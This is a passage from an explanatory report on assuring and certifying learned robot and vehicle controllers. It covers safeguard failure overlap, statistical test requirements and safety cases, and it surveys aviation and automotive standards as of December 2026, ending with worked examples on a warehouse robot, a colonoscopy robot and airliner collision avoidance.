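| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |

If a shared cause disables the safeguard in 10% of the controller's failures, improving the safeguard's miss rate in the other 90% from one in a thousand to one in a million would reduce accidents by less than 1%. Removing the shared cause would help far more.

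To measure this overlap, engineers have to test the safeguard on the controller's own failures rather than on random inputs. If it catches 29 out of 29, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10%. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 0.1%, it would have to catch 2,995 out of 2,995. At one failure per 1,000 hours, collecting that many would take about 3 million hours of operation. A simulator can produce failures much faster, but it won't include problems such as a dirty lens unless someone has thought to model them.

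Good design is therefore more practical than measurement. A laser scanner with its own processor and power supply shares few causes of failure with a camera-based network, and a fixed distance rule has no training data to share with it. The robot arm's monitor is a weaker second layer. It let through 19 of 83 unsafe runs, so if real faults resembled the simulated ones, it would cut the accident rate by a factor of about four.

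### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Farrell and colleagues describe one for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. Its engineers divided the mission into smaller claims using Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams the argument and evidence behind each claim. They also drew bowtie diagrams, which place a hazard in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and safeguards in between. The evidence included verification of the networks that interpret sonar, verification of parts of the closed loop, and simulation.

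For the car with the shield, the top claim might be that it hits a stationary obstacle less than once in 30,000 hours. The proof establishes that no collision occurs if the brakes and the sensor perform as assumed. Suppose tests show that the brakes perform worse than assumed less than once in 100,000 hours, and the sensor less than once in 50,000. Adding the two rates gives at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, or about one in 33,000 hours, which just meets the claim. If each test result has 95% confidence, the total has at least 90%. Because the proof adds nothing to this total, a better sensor could lower it but a better proof could not.

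A semi-formal result can support a smaller claim in such an argument, for example about how often the network will trigger the shield. A controller that triggers it every few seconds may be safe but useless, and puts more demand on the brakes.

It also matters who can check the evidence. Ghalan and colleagues point out that bound propagation requires the network's weights, so an outside assessor can repeat the proof only if the developer shares them. By contrast, anyone with access to the machine can repeat a driving test.

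### What rules and standards accept in December 2026

None of the main standards for aircraft or road vehicles requires a formal proof about a learned controller. Most would accept one as evidence.

| Standard or rule | What it covers | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Software on aircraft | Credited if the method is sound, never required |
| EASA guidance and proposed rules | Machine learning in aviation | Can support some objectives, not required |
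| ED-324 / ARP6983 (draft) | Machine learning in aviation, up to level C | Addressed, not required |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | Can count as evidence in the safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Can count as evidence in the safety argument |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping | Absent |

American and European regulators accept DO-178C as the standard for aircraft software. Its requirements get stricter as the potential effect of a failure gets worse, from level E (no effect on safety) to level A (catastrophic). DO-333, its formal-methods supplement, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They must justify that the method is sound, which excludes verdicts based on sampled bounds, such as those of ε-ProVe. Developers could at most present such verdicts as test results.

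DO-178C fits neural networks badly in other ways. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that the standard assumes engineers can trace the program back to written requirements, which they cannot do for a network's weights. It also requires engineers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, but a single test can give 100% coverage of a neural network because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

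The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore developing separate rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA asks in its guidance for evidence about the training data, performance and robustness, and for quantified limits on how the network will generalise to new inputs. Testing and theory can both contribute. EASA initially accepts only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at levels A or B. It also does not lower a network's assigned level merely because the network is part of a larger system.

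EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project with Collins Aerospace, found that formal methods can help meet several objectives in the guidance, including robustness and intended behaviour. The demonstration used a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so the stakes are much lower than in flight control.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that reinforcement learning would follow later, along with a second proposal to fit the rules to each area of aviation. In September 2026 *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward those specific requirements. EASA's guidance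 has gone further than the rules, with a draft published in June 2026 that adds reinforcement learning and operations without a person present (EASA, 2026). The draft was open for comment until August.

In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) argued that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. For example, an aviation company's AI tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. This example concerns tools rather than onboard controllers, but the same reasoning applies to an independent safeguard.

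The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983 or ED-324. They had planned to publish it in June 2026, but as of December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of December 31. According to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only offline supervised learning at level C or below. The draft addresses formal methods, which are the subject of an episode in EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) video series. Reinforcement learning is left to a later issue, and EUROCAE aims to publish an analysis of what is missing by June 2027. Most of the robot controllers in the verification literature would therefore fall outside the first issue because of how they were trained, regardless of what had been proved about them.

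The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins supplied a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the company deliberately chose a level D function, whose failure has only minor effects and which leaves the decision to the pilot.

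For cars, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Ghalan and colleagues point out that engineers following these standards are expected to list the ways a component can fail, which is hard to do for a network that turns images into steering commands. UL 4600 requires a safety case but lets the developer choose the evidence, which can include proofs, sampled estimates and road tests. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, calls for a similar argument about a vehicle's AI components.

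UN Regulation No. 157 allows cars to keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. Approval depends on an audit of the manufacturer's safety process and on tests on a track and on public roads. The UN's broader text on automated driving systems adds a safety case and reporting from vehicles in use, but neither requires a mathematical proof.

### A warehouse robot, an endoscope and an airliner

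A warehouse robot is the easiest case. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checks the distance between a ceiling-mounted robot and a human worker, using limits based on standards for robots that work near people. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second and a person walks towards it at 1.6. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres and the robot 0.25, so the monitor must act while they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus an allowance for sensor error.

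If an independent laser scanner triggers the stop, the learned controller needs no formal proof of safety. Engineers can choose the controller by its violation rate and run it for a few thousand hours to find out how often it gets stuck or clips a shelf. They still have to check that the scanner detects the hazard and that stopping removes it. A scanner mounted at shin height will not detect a person on a ladder, and a hoist that stops suddenly leaves its load swinging.

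In robotic colonoscopy, a learned controller could steer a flexible camera tube through the colon. If the tube pushes too hard, it can tear the colon wall, which can be fatal. Suppose doctors cause a tear in 3 out of 10,000 procedures. Showing that the robot is no worse would take about 10,000 procedures without a tear, so testing cannot show this before the robot treats its first patients. Patients also differ in ways that a simulator may not reproduce, such as scars from earlier surgery.

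A limit on pushing force is simple enough to verify and does not depend on the camera, but diseased tissue can tear at forces below the limit, and a sensor at the outer end of a looped tube may not measure the force at the tip. A supervising doctor adds limited protection because the doctor and the controller rely on the same image, and fluid on the lens can obscure it for both. EASA warns aviation regulators that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the same applies here. A semi-formal assessment, combined with a force limit and a doctor ready to take over, could justify closely supervised trials but not unsupervised use.

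A semi-formal assessment is not enough for collision avoidance on an airliner. A failure could kill hundreds of people, the aircraft cannot stop, and the pilot of the other aircraft may act unexpectedly. Little else can catch the system's mistakes, because it is the safeguard for when air traffic control and the pilots have failed to keep the aircraft apart. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, identifies collision avoidance as an area where AI is promising but how to certify it is still uncertain.

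Sampling can still help engineers choose between candidate networks and find dangerous encounters early. To justify deployment, they would also need to check the network against every point of the original lookup table, prove that the aircraft stay apart under realistic pilot delays, and simulate millions of encounters with noisy sensors. Even with that evidence, the network would fall outside the current rules if its failure counts as hazardous or catastrophic. Training a network offline to copy a table is a permitted technique, but EASA's initial guidance and the draft standard both cover nothing more critical than level C.
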